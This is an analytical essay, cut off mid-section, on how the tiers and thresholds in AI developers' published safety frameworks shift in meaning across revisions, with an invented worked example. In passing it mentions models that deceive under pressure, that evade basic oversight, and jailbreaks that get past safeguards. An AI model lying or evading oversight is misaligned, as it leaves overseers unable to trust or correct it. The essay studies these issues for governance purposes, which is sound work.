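# How the meaning of risk categories in AI safety frameworks changes over time

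## What a risk category consists of and how its meaning can change

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for testing its most capable models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. Most frameworks cover the same few dangers: help with making biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI (2023) followed that December and Google DeepMind (2024) the next May. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. A risk tier is a named step on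 a framework's scale; OpenAI's current tiers are High and Critical.

Developers sort models this way because strong safeguards cost money and hinder legitimate users, so a company does not want them on every model. A company also has to judge its own product when it most wants to release it. By writing down the categories beforehand, it commits to what it will do if a model has a given capability. Regulators have taken up the idea. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

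All three companies have rewritten their promises. Google DeepMind (2025) replaced its first version within nine months.

| Framework | Version | Date | Names of its tiers or thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | AI Safety Levels (ASL), for models and safeguards alike |
| | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Capability Thresholds; ASL for safeguards only |
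| | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Capability thresholds described by topic; ASL for safeguards already in place |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta | 18 December 2023 | Low, Medium, High, Critical |
| | 2 | 15 April 2025 | High, Critical |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Critical Capability Levels |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Critical Capability Levels |
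| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |

Anthropic made six other, smaller revisions. The latest, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind added a lower step, Tracked Capability Levels, to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). OpenAI has kept its second version longest, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new one was on the way.

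### The five parts of a category

A tier has a label, a definition, a test, a standard of proof and a consequence. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, one tier for biological and chemical risk has the label High. Its definition covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so the tier does not depend on whether complete beginners would succeed. The tools of 2021 are the baseline, meaning the situation without the model against which OpenAI measures added danger. Other companies choose other baselines. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

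The test is the evidence a developer collects to decide whether a model fits the definition. Nobody can check directly whether a model would help to make a weapon, so developers rely on indirect evidence such as exam questions, laboratory trials with volunteers and expert judgement. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated evaluations often and adds slower "deep dives" by experts. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches a Critical Capability Level. If a model reaches an alert threshold and staff conclude that it is still far from the level and that the risks remain acceptable, they may update the threshold without changing the definition of the level.

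The standard of proof is what a developer must show, and how sure it must be, before it says that a model has or has not reached a threshold. One company might act only once it has shown that a model is dangerous, while another might act unless it has shown that the model is not dangerous. The two will agree about very weak and very strong models but disagree about those in between. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI took the more cautious approach to an unreleased model named Astra, writing that it could not rule out capabilities at the Critical tier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 for similar reasons.

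The last part of a risk category is the consequence, which is what the framework requires the developer to do once a model is in the tier. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs these safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

In practice, the category means all of these parts together. The word High alone doesn't tell a reader what the other four are, and the company can change any of them while keeping the word. Semantic drift here means a change in what a category means in practice while its name stays the same or seems comparable. The definition includes names that seem comparable because readers also apply a word's meaning at one company to another. Microsoft, for example, also has tiers called High and Critical, but it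 rates a model Critical if it makes it much easier for a low-skilled person to build a known weapon. At OpenAI, help for a novice with a known weapon is High, and Critical begins with highly dangerous novel threats or with a model that can do the whole job without people. The definitions don't match exactly, since Microsoft's low-skilled actor may know less than OpenAI's novice, but the same finding could plausibly be rated differently at each company.

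### An invented example: Level 3

Suppose a developer has a risk category called Level 3. A model belongs in it if the share of science graduates who can complete a certain dangerous laboratory procedure is at least 20 percentage points higher among those with access to the model than among those with only a search engine. The developer runs a trial with 200 volunteers, half in each group, and classifies the model by its best estimate of the difference. It must not release a Level 3 model until outside experts have tried and failed to break the safeguards.

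In the trial, 45 of the 100 volunteers with the model finish the procedure, compared with 20 of the 100 with the search engine. The gain is 25 percentage points, which puts the model in Level 3. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval, the range of gains that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 12 to 38 points. The following examples change one part of the category at a time and keep the model the same.

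| Part changed | New rule | What happens to the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Level 3" becomes "Elevated" | Still in the tier, with the same response |
| Definition | The comparison group gets last year's chatbot, and 35 of 100 finish | The gain is 10 points; out of the tier |
| Test | A written exam with a pass mark of 80% replaces the trial; the model scores 72% | Out of the tier |
| Standard of proof | The whole interval must lie above 20 points | The interval starts at 12; out of the tier |
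| Consequence | The developer may release once it has published a risk assessment | In the tier, but with a weaker check before release |

Only the change of label, the one that every reader would notice, makes no difference.

The other changes all loosen the tier, but changing the same parts can also tighten it. If 35 of the 100 volunteers finish with a weaker model, its gain is 15 points, and the original rules keep it out of Level 3. If the developer must instead rule out a gain of 20 points, the model enters Level 3, because the interval for its gain runs from about 3 to 27 points, which includes 20.

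Changes can also cancel out. For example, a revision might give the comparison group last year's chatbot and also require the developer to rule out a gain of 20 points. The stronger model would then show a gain of only 10 points, but the interval would reach about 23, so the model would remain in Level 3. The verdict would be the same even though two of the five parts had changed, so an unchanged verdict is weak evidence that a category still means what it did.

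### Capability, risk and protection

Much confusion about these categories comes from using one word for three different things. A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk level describes how likely and how severe harm is once the safeguards are working. A safeguard level describes which protections are in place. Google DeepMind explicitly separates the first two. It assesses "inherent risk" by comparing a model's abilities with the company's capability levels as if there were no mitigations, then assesses the "residual risk" that the mitigations leave. OpenAI writes separate Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, and an internal group reads both before it advises on release.

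A model can cross a threshold and still pose little risk. Anthropic publishes a recurring assessment of catastrophic risk across its models, the Risk Report, and METR reviewed part of the August 2026 edition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

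A model's risk level can also change when the model and its safeguards stay the same. When Google DeepMind decides whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. It reasons that if those models are equally capable and poorly protected, releasing its own probably adds little danger. So the same model's risk could be judged unacceptable in March and acceptable in June because another company released a comparable, poorly protected model in between.

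Risk categories are harder to follow because frameworks use similar terms for different things. A Critical Capability Level describes what a model can do, whereas Anthropic's AI Safety Level (ASL) now describes safeguards. In the first version of Anthropic's policy, "ASL" referred to both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 it has referred only to safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) accordingly describes the ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures. Readers therefore need to know when the phrase "an ASL-3 model" was written to interpret it. Microsoft sorts capabilities into low, medium, high and critical "risk" levels, and its "low" for weapons means that the model offers nothing beyond public information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead uses "low" to rate the expected harm from a problem, which can be low even when the model is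 very capable.

### Telling drift from its neighbours

When a developer's verdict changes, an outsider has to work out why. Sometimes a more capable model has moved up a fixed scale. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical tier for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that tier. The company had gathered more evidence since August and now believed that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 tiers, so this change was not drift in the meaning of the category.

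An announced correction is different because the developer changes the text and says so. After Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, readers pointed out that one of its thresholds could refer either to doubling the pace of AI progress or to doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) chose the first meaning and published the new version with a redline, a copy that marks every difference from the previous version. Such a correction may still change what the category means in practice, but readers can see the change and dispute it.

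Outsiders learn of an unannounced change only if the developer later tells them. Such changes are most likely in tests, since a company can replace a test without editing its policy. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had replaced the placeholder tasks its policy specified for measuring autonomy, even though on one reading the policy required it to revise the text as well. Anthropic considered the new tests better, and they may well have been, but for a while they did not match the written policy.

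A new reading of unchanged text is the hardest of these to detect, because comparing versions shows no difference. Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research has had the same wording since July 2026. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read that wording alongside a METR investigation and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold. Three days later, Anthropic said in its report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

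Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company's two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where its research is heading. The text allows for this because it covers progress that Anthropic observes "or expects". But a reader who thought a capability threshold was something a particular model either reaches or doesn't would have to revise that view. Evidence was also arriving week by week, so it is difficult to tell from outside how much of the change came from new facts and how much from a new interpretation of the text.

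A risk category's meaning can change without bad faith or even a decision to change it. As testers get better at drawing out what a model can do, the same model scores higher on the same test, which makes the tier stricter. The tier can also become looser if a framework measures added danger against the tools people can get today. Each good free model that appears then makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison, which raises the threshold even though nobody has edited it. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline prevents this, but it also means that a model can count as High even if it adds nothing to what free rivals already offer.

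## How thresholds have been reworded and tiers added, dropped or renamed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all reworded individual thresholds and restructured their scales. Restructuring makes it harder to compare models over time, because a model's old rating may have no clear place on the new scale.

### OpenAI drops two tiers and a risk

In December 2023, OpenAI's framework had four tiers (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and four risk areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This fits the old rules, which let the company release a model rated Medium as freely as one rated Low. But readers can no longer see when a new model has climbed from Low to Medium, because both now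 count as below High.

High and Critical kept their names, but OpenAI changed what they cover. For weapons, the definitions compare as follows.

| Tier | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | An expert could develop a novel threat, or a person with basic training could create a CBRN threat | A novice could create "known biological or chemical threats" |
| Critical | An expert could develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all could create a known one, or the model could do the whole job with tools and no people | An expert could develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or the model could do the whole job with tools and no people |

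Most models would probably land in the same tier under both versions, but some would move down. A model that helps an expert devise a novel but less dangerous threat would have been rated High in 2023 but would now reach neither tier. A model that lets people with no training make a known weapon would drop from Critical to High.

The old ratings are also harder to convert to the current tiers because OpenAI used to rate each model twice, before and after adding safeguards, and used the second rating to decide whether it could release the model. The current tiers describe capability alone. A model that OpenAI listed as Medium after safeguards might therefore be High today, and a reader would need its rating from before safeguards to find out.

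Persuasion ratings have no current equivalent. OpenAI rated its o1 model Medium for persuasion in 2024, then dropped the category a few months later. The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. It now addresses them through its usage rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations.

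Google DeepMind, by contrast, has added a Critical Capability Level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, although it calls this level exploratory. The same model could therefore cross a severe-risk threshold in Google DeepMind's framework while the other company's framework has no threshold for that capability.

OpenAI moved some other dangers into "research categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds. It split model autonomy into three parts and kept tiers only for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The other two, carrying out long tasks without direction and surviving or replicating independently, became research categories. An old model autonomy rating doesn't show which of the three it was based on, so nobody can divide it among them.

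OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category, partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also pointed to physical barriers, such as access to fissile material. Both are sensible reasons not to publish a precise threshold, but the first is about what OpenAI can measure and does not show that the danger is small.

### Google DeepMind adds a lower step

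In April 2026, a year after OpenAI removed its lower tiers, Google DeepMind added a tier below its Critical Capability Levels. The new Tracked Capability Levels cover risks that are significant but not severe. For weapons, the two levels have nearly the same definition, and both concern help for "low to medium resourced actors" in the company's reference scenarios. The critical level requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", while the tracked level requires a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

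The boundary between them therefore depends on the words "significant" and "severe". OpenAI gives an order of magnitude for severe harm, but Google DeepMind's glossary quantifies neither word, so two careful assessors could agree about what a model can do and still classify it differently.

An older model that had already reached the critical level for weapons would stay there on this scale, provided that the company still interprets that level in the same way. A model that had not reached it could now be above or below the tracked level, and someone would have to look at its test results again to find out which. The same problem arises for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation, which have no tracked level.

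Google DeepMind dropped its separate, exploratory risk area for misalignment and combined misalignment with AI research in a new area. The tracked level in that area concerns "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it can learn enough about its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

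The new step lets Google DeepMind report that a model has become more dangerous before it reaches the critical level. It also changes what "below the Critical Capability Level" means for weapons. This used to be the lowest result a model could get, but it now includes models that already need safeguards of their own.

### Anthropic gives up its numbered levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. In its 2023 announcement, it grouped two quite different abilities under ASL-3, which covered systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or "show low-level autonomous capabilities".

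Anthropic dismantled this scheme in three steps. In October 2024 it introduced separate thresholds for weapons and for AI research, and kept the levels for safeguards. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help, into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would not by itself require stronger safeguards.

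In March 2025 Anthropic gave the thresholds their own numbers, such as CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4. These numbers didn't always match those of the safeguard levels. For example, a model at AI R&D-4 needed the ASL-3 Security Standard. In the same revision, Anthropic acknowledged that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It therefore dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below.

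In February 2026, Anthropic stopped numbering its thresholds and began naming each one by its subject, such as "Novel chemical/biological weapons production". It still uses ASLs to describe its current protections. For future models, it now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk, because it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid", as it writes in the latest version.

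An ASL-2 rating from 2023 is fairly easy to translate into the terms of later versions. A model with that rating offered no weapons information more useful than a search engine's, so it would fall below all the later weapons thresholds. An ASL-3 rating would be ambiguous, because a model could have received it for autonomy alone. Under the October 2024 revision, that model would have reached a checkpoint but had no tier.

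The named thresholds make it clearer what a model can do, but they have no order. Anyone could tell that ASL-4 was worse than ASL-3, but a model that can help design novel weapons isn't ranked above or below one that can automate research.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic has changed its weapons thresholds in every major version of its policy and in two of the smaller ones.

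| Version | Threshold for ordinary users | Threshold for stronger teams |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 (1.0) | ASL-3: systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared to non-AI baselines" | Not yet defined |
| October 2024 (2.0) | Ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | None |
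| March 2025 (2.1) | Same wording, now called CBRN-3 | CBRN-4: ability to "substantially uplift CBRN development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" |
| February 2026 (3.0) | Same users, but only chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Ability to "significantly help threat actors" with weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" |
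| May 2026 (3.3) | Unchanged | Ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose shortage now holds back novel weapons, with effects "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" |

The October 2024 wording was much easier to test than the original because it specified a kind of person, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, rather than referring to catastrophic misuse in general. In an appendix, Anthropic added that this person has funding and up to a year, but starts without specialised expertise. The baseline was what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023.

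Even so, the document contained two versions of the threshold. The main text covered help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that helped only with obtaining a weapon would meet the threshold in the appendix but arguably not the one in the main text. Anthropic also wrote that it was uncertain where to set the threshold and therefore kept a confidential list of specific abilities that would call for stronger protections. It planned to keep the list up to date and share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. The public therefore could not read part of what the threshold meant in practice, and Anthropic could change that part without changing the published text.

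In March 2025, Anthropic added the threshold for state programmes above the existing one, without changing earlier ratings. A model meets it if it can raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. A model could do this by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing methods or sharply lowering technical barriers.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed nuclear and radiological weapons from both thresholds. It also narrowed the threshold for ordinary users to weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. In the upper threshold, it replaced state programmes with "threat actors", giving moderately resourced teams of experts as an example. This covered more groups, but the weapon now had to be capable of far more damage than COVID-19 caused.

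Anthropic replaced the upper threshold again three months later. The current text describes a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if it lets this team design and deploy a weapon from start to finish when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of these specialists. It said it wanted the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new wording is narrower.

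Two hypothetical models test this objection. The first helps a team that already has a world-leading specialist, and cuts the time needed to develop a weapon far worse than COVID-19 from five years to two. This is significant help, so the model meets the February threshold, but it arguably does not meet the May threshold because it has not replaced the specialist. The second model does replace such a specialist, but for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. It meets the May threshold but not the February one, which requires damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

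So the threshold came to cover fewer kinds of help but a wider range in the amount of harm. Mowshowitz's objection still has force, because a model will probably be able to speed up experts before it can replace them, and the May wording doesn't cover that earlier stage. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, always counts a commitment that moves in both directions as weakened, with a note that the change was mixed. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't establish which of the two models is more likely to exist.

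Anthropic's reason is plausible too. If the main obstacle to a novel pandemic weapon is a shortage of a few hundred experts, it makes sense to watch for a model that can stand in for one of them. The earlier wording, "significantly help", could cover anything from summarising papers to designing the weapon. The new text gives assessors a clearer question, but a model may have to be more dangerous before it meets the threshold.

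### Numbers that disappear

Some revisions replace a number with a description. In August 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, limited deployment to models with a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model states under pressure to lie with what it states otherwise. xAI later replaced this limit with a qualitative criterion.

The limit was a weak safety standard because a model could lie almost half the time and still pass. It also applied to only one benchmark, and a developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark without making it honest elsewhere. But anyone with access to the model could run the same test and compare the result with xAI's promise. With a qualitative criterion, an outsider who disagrees with xAI's verdict has no number to test it against. Zhu found that xAI had published five versions of its framework without explaining any of the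 four revisions.

Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the next threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one risk area to establish this margin and that its methods could not make confident predictions of that kind. The new version of the policy asked for informal estimates instead. The sixfold figure had implied more precision than the company could deliver, so removing it made the policy more accurate about what the tests could show.

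Readers lose much more when a description replaces xAI's number than when one replaces Anthropic's, because outsiders could check xAI's number, while even Anthropic could not reliably check its own.

### Baselines that move

A threshold with an undated baseline rises as ordinary tools improve, and the effect is greatest when models improve in small steps.

Suppose that 20% of volunteers can complete a dangerous procedure with a search engine, and that a model crosses the threshold if it adds at least 20 percentage points. Each year, the best new model raises the success rate by 8 points. If testers always compare a new model with the previous year's tools, they will measure a gain of 8 points and no model will cross the threshold, even though 60% of volunteers will succeed after five years. If they compare every model with the search engine instead, the third model will show a gain of 24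 points and cross the threshold.

Developers have chosen quite different baselines, and some of their thresholds state none.

| Threshold | Comparison | Is it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2023) | "search engines or textbooks" | No date, but excludes AI |
| Anthropic, CBRN weapons (2024) | Online resources of 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (2026) | None stated | No |
| Anthropic, novel weapons (May 2026) | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Mostly |
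| Google DeepMind, misuse levels (2026) | A world without generative AI | No date, but excludes generative AI |
| OpenAI, High for weapons (2025) | Tools of 2021 | Yes |
| OpenAI, High for cybersecurity (2025) | "existing bottlenecks" | No |

Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons had a fixed 2023 baseline until February 2026, when the company dropped the appendix that contained it. "Significantly help" now has no stated point of comparison. Assessors may well keep using 2023, but the wording would also allow a later year.

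The threshold for novel weapons refers to the expertise that is "currently" the main barrier, which could change if AI makes that expertise common. The example in its footnote refers to 2023, so the baseline is probably fixed at that year, but stating the date in the threshold itself would be safer.

OpenAI's High threshold for weapons includes a date, and its AI research thresholds refer to 2024, but its High threshold for cybersecurity has no date. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets".

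Both of those phrases can change in meaning. Once attackers can rent a rival's model that automates such attacks, someone could argue that the bottleneck is already gone, so OpenAI's next model doesn't remove it. And as defenders use AI to fix their software, a system that counted as reasonably hardened in 2025 may later seem poorly protected, so a model would need more skill to qualify. Either reading would make the tier harder to reach without any edit to the text. OpenAI has shown no sign of reading it this way, and in September it placed its Astra model in the tier above. Adding a date to the text would still remove the doubt.

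A dated baseline keeps a threshold's definition fixed, but testers cannot recreate the conditions of 2021. Search engines now give AI-written answers, and many volunteers have learned from chatbots for years. If the comparison group does better for these reasons, the trial will underestimate how much the model adds to the tools of 2021. Anthropic conceded in 2024 that its comparison with 2023 was "hard to make in practice" and described the date as a way to clarify what the threshold meant.

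### Were the first thresholds bound to change?

Developers have a serious argument for rewording thresholds. Anthropic wrote in its first policy that the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI Safety Levels would deal with systems that nobody had built. It said any attempt to define all the levels in 2023 would "almost certainly not stand the test of time", and compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it". A developer that refused to change its early guesses would end up testing for the wrong things and spending money on strong safeguards for the wrong models, without making anyone safer.

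Several of the changes fit this argument well. Anthropic had deliberately left the upper levels undefined, and in March 2025 it filled one in with the threshold for state programmes. Google DeepMind's tracked levels cover harms that its first thresholds were too high to catch. When Anthropic turned autonomous replication into a checkpoint, it explained that it had originally wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats" and now thought this one was set too low to justify stronger safeguards. That explanation also fits the argument, although Anthropic's changelog doesn't include the evidence for it.

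The argument is less convincing for OpenAI's removal of persuasion. OpenAI cited a year of experience and outside research, but it did not report that persuasive AI had proved less dangerous than it had feared. In the same revision, it adopted a set of criteria and removed persuasion for failing them. A company may reasonably limit its framework to mass death and economic catastrophe, but that is a decision about which harms to include, and better knowledge of the threat would not have forced it.

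It also doesn't explain much about the May 2026 threshold for novel weapons. By then Anthropic had been working with these categories for more than two and a half years, and the text it replaced was three months old. The February wording may have been a poor draft, and if so, correcting it quickly was better than leaving it in place. But a change this late affects models already in development, and Anthropic knows more than its readers about what those models can do. Outsiders cannot tell from a short phrase about tracking the threat better whether the company learned something about weapons or about its models.

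The argument cannot be tested for xAI's dishonesty limit. xAI may have found that MASK was a bad measure, or it may have wanted more freedom to release its models, but it published no reason that would help anyone tell which.

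## How the required response to a tier has changed

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) had an upper threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. A model that crossed it would need at least enough security to stop a hostile government from stealing its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept the same measure for this threshold, two years of AI progress in one year. But it moved the security requirement to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

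A model that met this standard would cross the threshold under both versions. From that, readers in 2025 could have concluded that Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against foreign intelligence services, but after the rewrite they could conclude only that Anthropic thought AI developers in general should provide that protection.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

When Anthropic announced its first policy in September 2023, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind. The company was firmer in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. It called its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

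The promise had an exception from the start. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version extended the exception to ordinary competitors. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then also have to put significant effort into making the case for regulation to the US government.

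In October 2024, Anthropic also changed what would happen if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. It kept its general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection, but added that if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels."

Suppose a model crosses a threshold and the required filter for dangerous questions will take two months to build. Under the 2023 promise, the company waits. Under the 2024 wording, it might release the model with a cruder filter that also blocks many harmless questions, if it judges the interim risk acceptable. This could be just as safe, and users would get the model sooner. However, the policy described the required safeguards in some detail, while it left the company much more room to judge whether a temporary substitute was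 acceptable.

### A footnote about insiders

The required response to a tier can also change when the developer redefines the safeguard that the tier calls for. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard, the protection against theft that its threshold for known weapons required. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government, from the standard's scope. The new one excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting for themselves. The threshold and the label ASL-3 stayed the same, but Anthropic could now meet the standard while defending against fewer of its own staff.

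Anthropic first put the standard into effect that same month. In the policy's changelog, it argued that the weapons threshold concerns large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It said a jailbreak, which gets around a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said few employees could steal a model, so they made little difference to the risk.

The first part of this argument is reasonable, because anyone can copy a jailbreak that works on every question. The second part is weaker, because even if few people could steal the weights, one employee who stole and published them would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic's case therefore depends on such a theft being unlikely, but the changelog gives no estimate of how likely it is.

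The current policy addresses insiders again at the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic plans to log its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. Anthropic goes further in its recommendations to the industry, advising developers to guard against malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive.

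### Company plans and industry recommendations

The February 2026 rewrite made a much larger change. For each threshold, Anthropic now states both what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Response in May 2025 | Anthropic's own plan, July 2026 | Its recommendation to the industry, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
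| Weapons beyond those (state programmes in 2025, novel weapons in 2026) | ASL-4 standards expected, but not yet written | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and policy proposals for governments | A similar argument covering well-resourced attackers, probably with security strong enough to resist states |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | At least ASL-4 security, with a written case about misaligned goals also expected | Ambitious security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests, better searches for jailbreaks, and public reports | Security that can probably resist states, protection against insiders, and a strong argument that models lack dangerous goals |

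The first row barely changed, and Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic mainly changed what it had promised for more dangerous models.

An appendix lists two cases in which Anthropic commits to delaying its own work. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their safety.

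Neither case covers close competitors with weak safeguards. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for the rewrite, so the omission is deliberate. Anthropic also promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, but that does not necessarily involve any delay.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's starting position has also changed. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when Anthropic knows little about its competitors, which it expects to happen often, because uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place instead of the stronger ones.

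### OpenAI and Meta

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk rating after safeguards was Medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or below. Since April 2025, OpenAI has been able to release a model rated High once its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI's rules used to bar the public release of a model that still rated High after safeguards, but the company can now sell a model that keeps its High rating. This does not necessarily make releases more dangerous, since both rules required safeguards for such a model. But under the old rule, outsiders could compare a model's remaining risk with the published definition of Medium. The new requirement that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce risk gives them much less to compare it with.

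OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. As a result, the safeguards that a High model needs now depend partly on what other companies have released.

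Meta made a similar change. Under its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta would not release a model rated "high" risk unless mitigations reduced the risk to "moderate". It later changed the response to high risk so that it can deploy a high-risk model with mitigations.

Suppose Meta's mitigations reduce a model's risk but leave it in the high category. The original rule would have kept the model inside the company, but the new one could allow its release. A reader who learned the category in early 2025 would take "high" to mean that Meta had held the model back. That reading would now be wrong, even if Meta had not edited the category's definition.

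### The arguments over Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's central argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic gave three further reasons when it announced the rewrite.

One problem was that the developer could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

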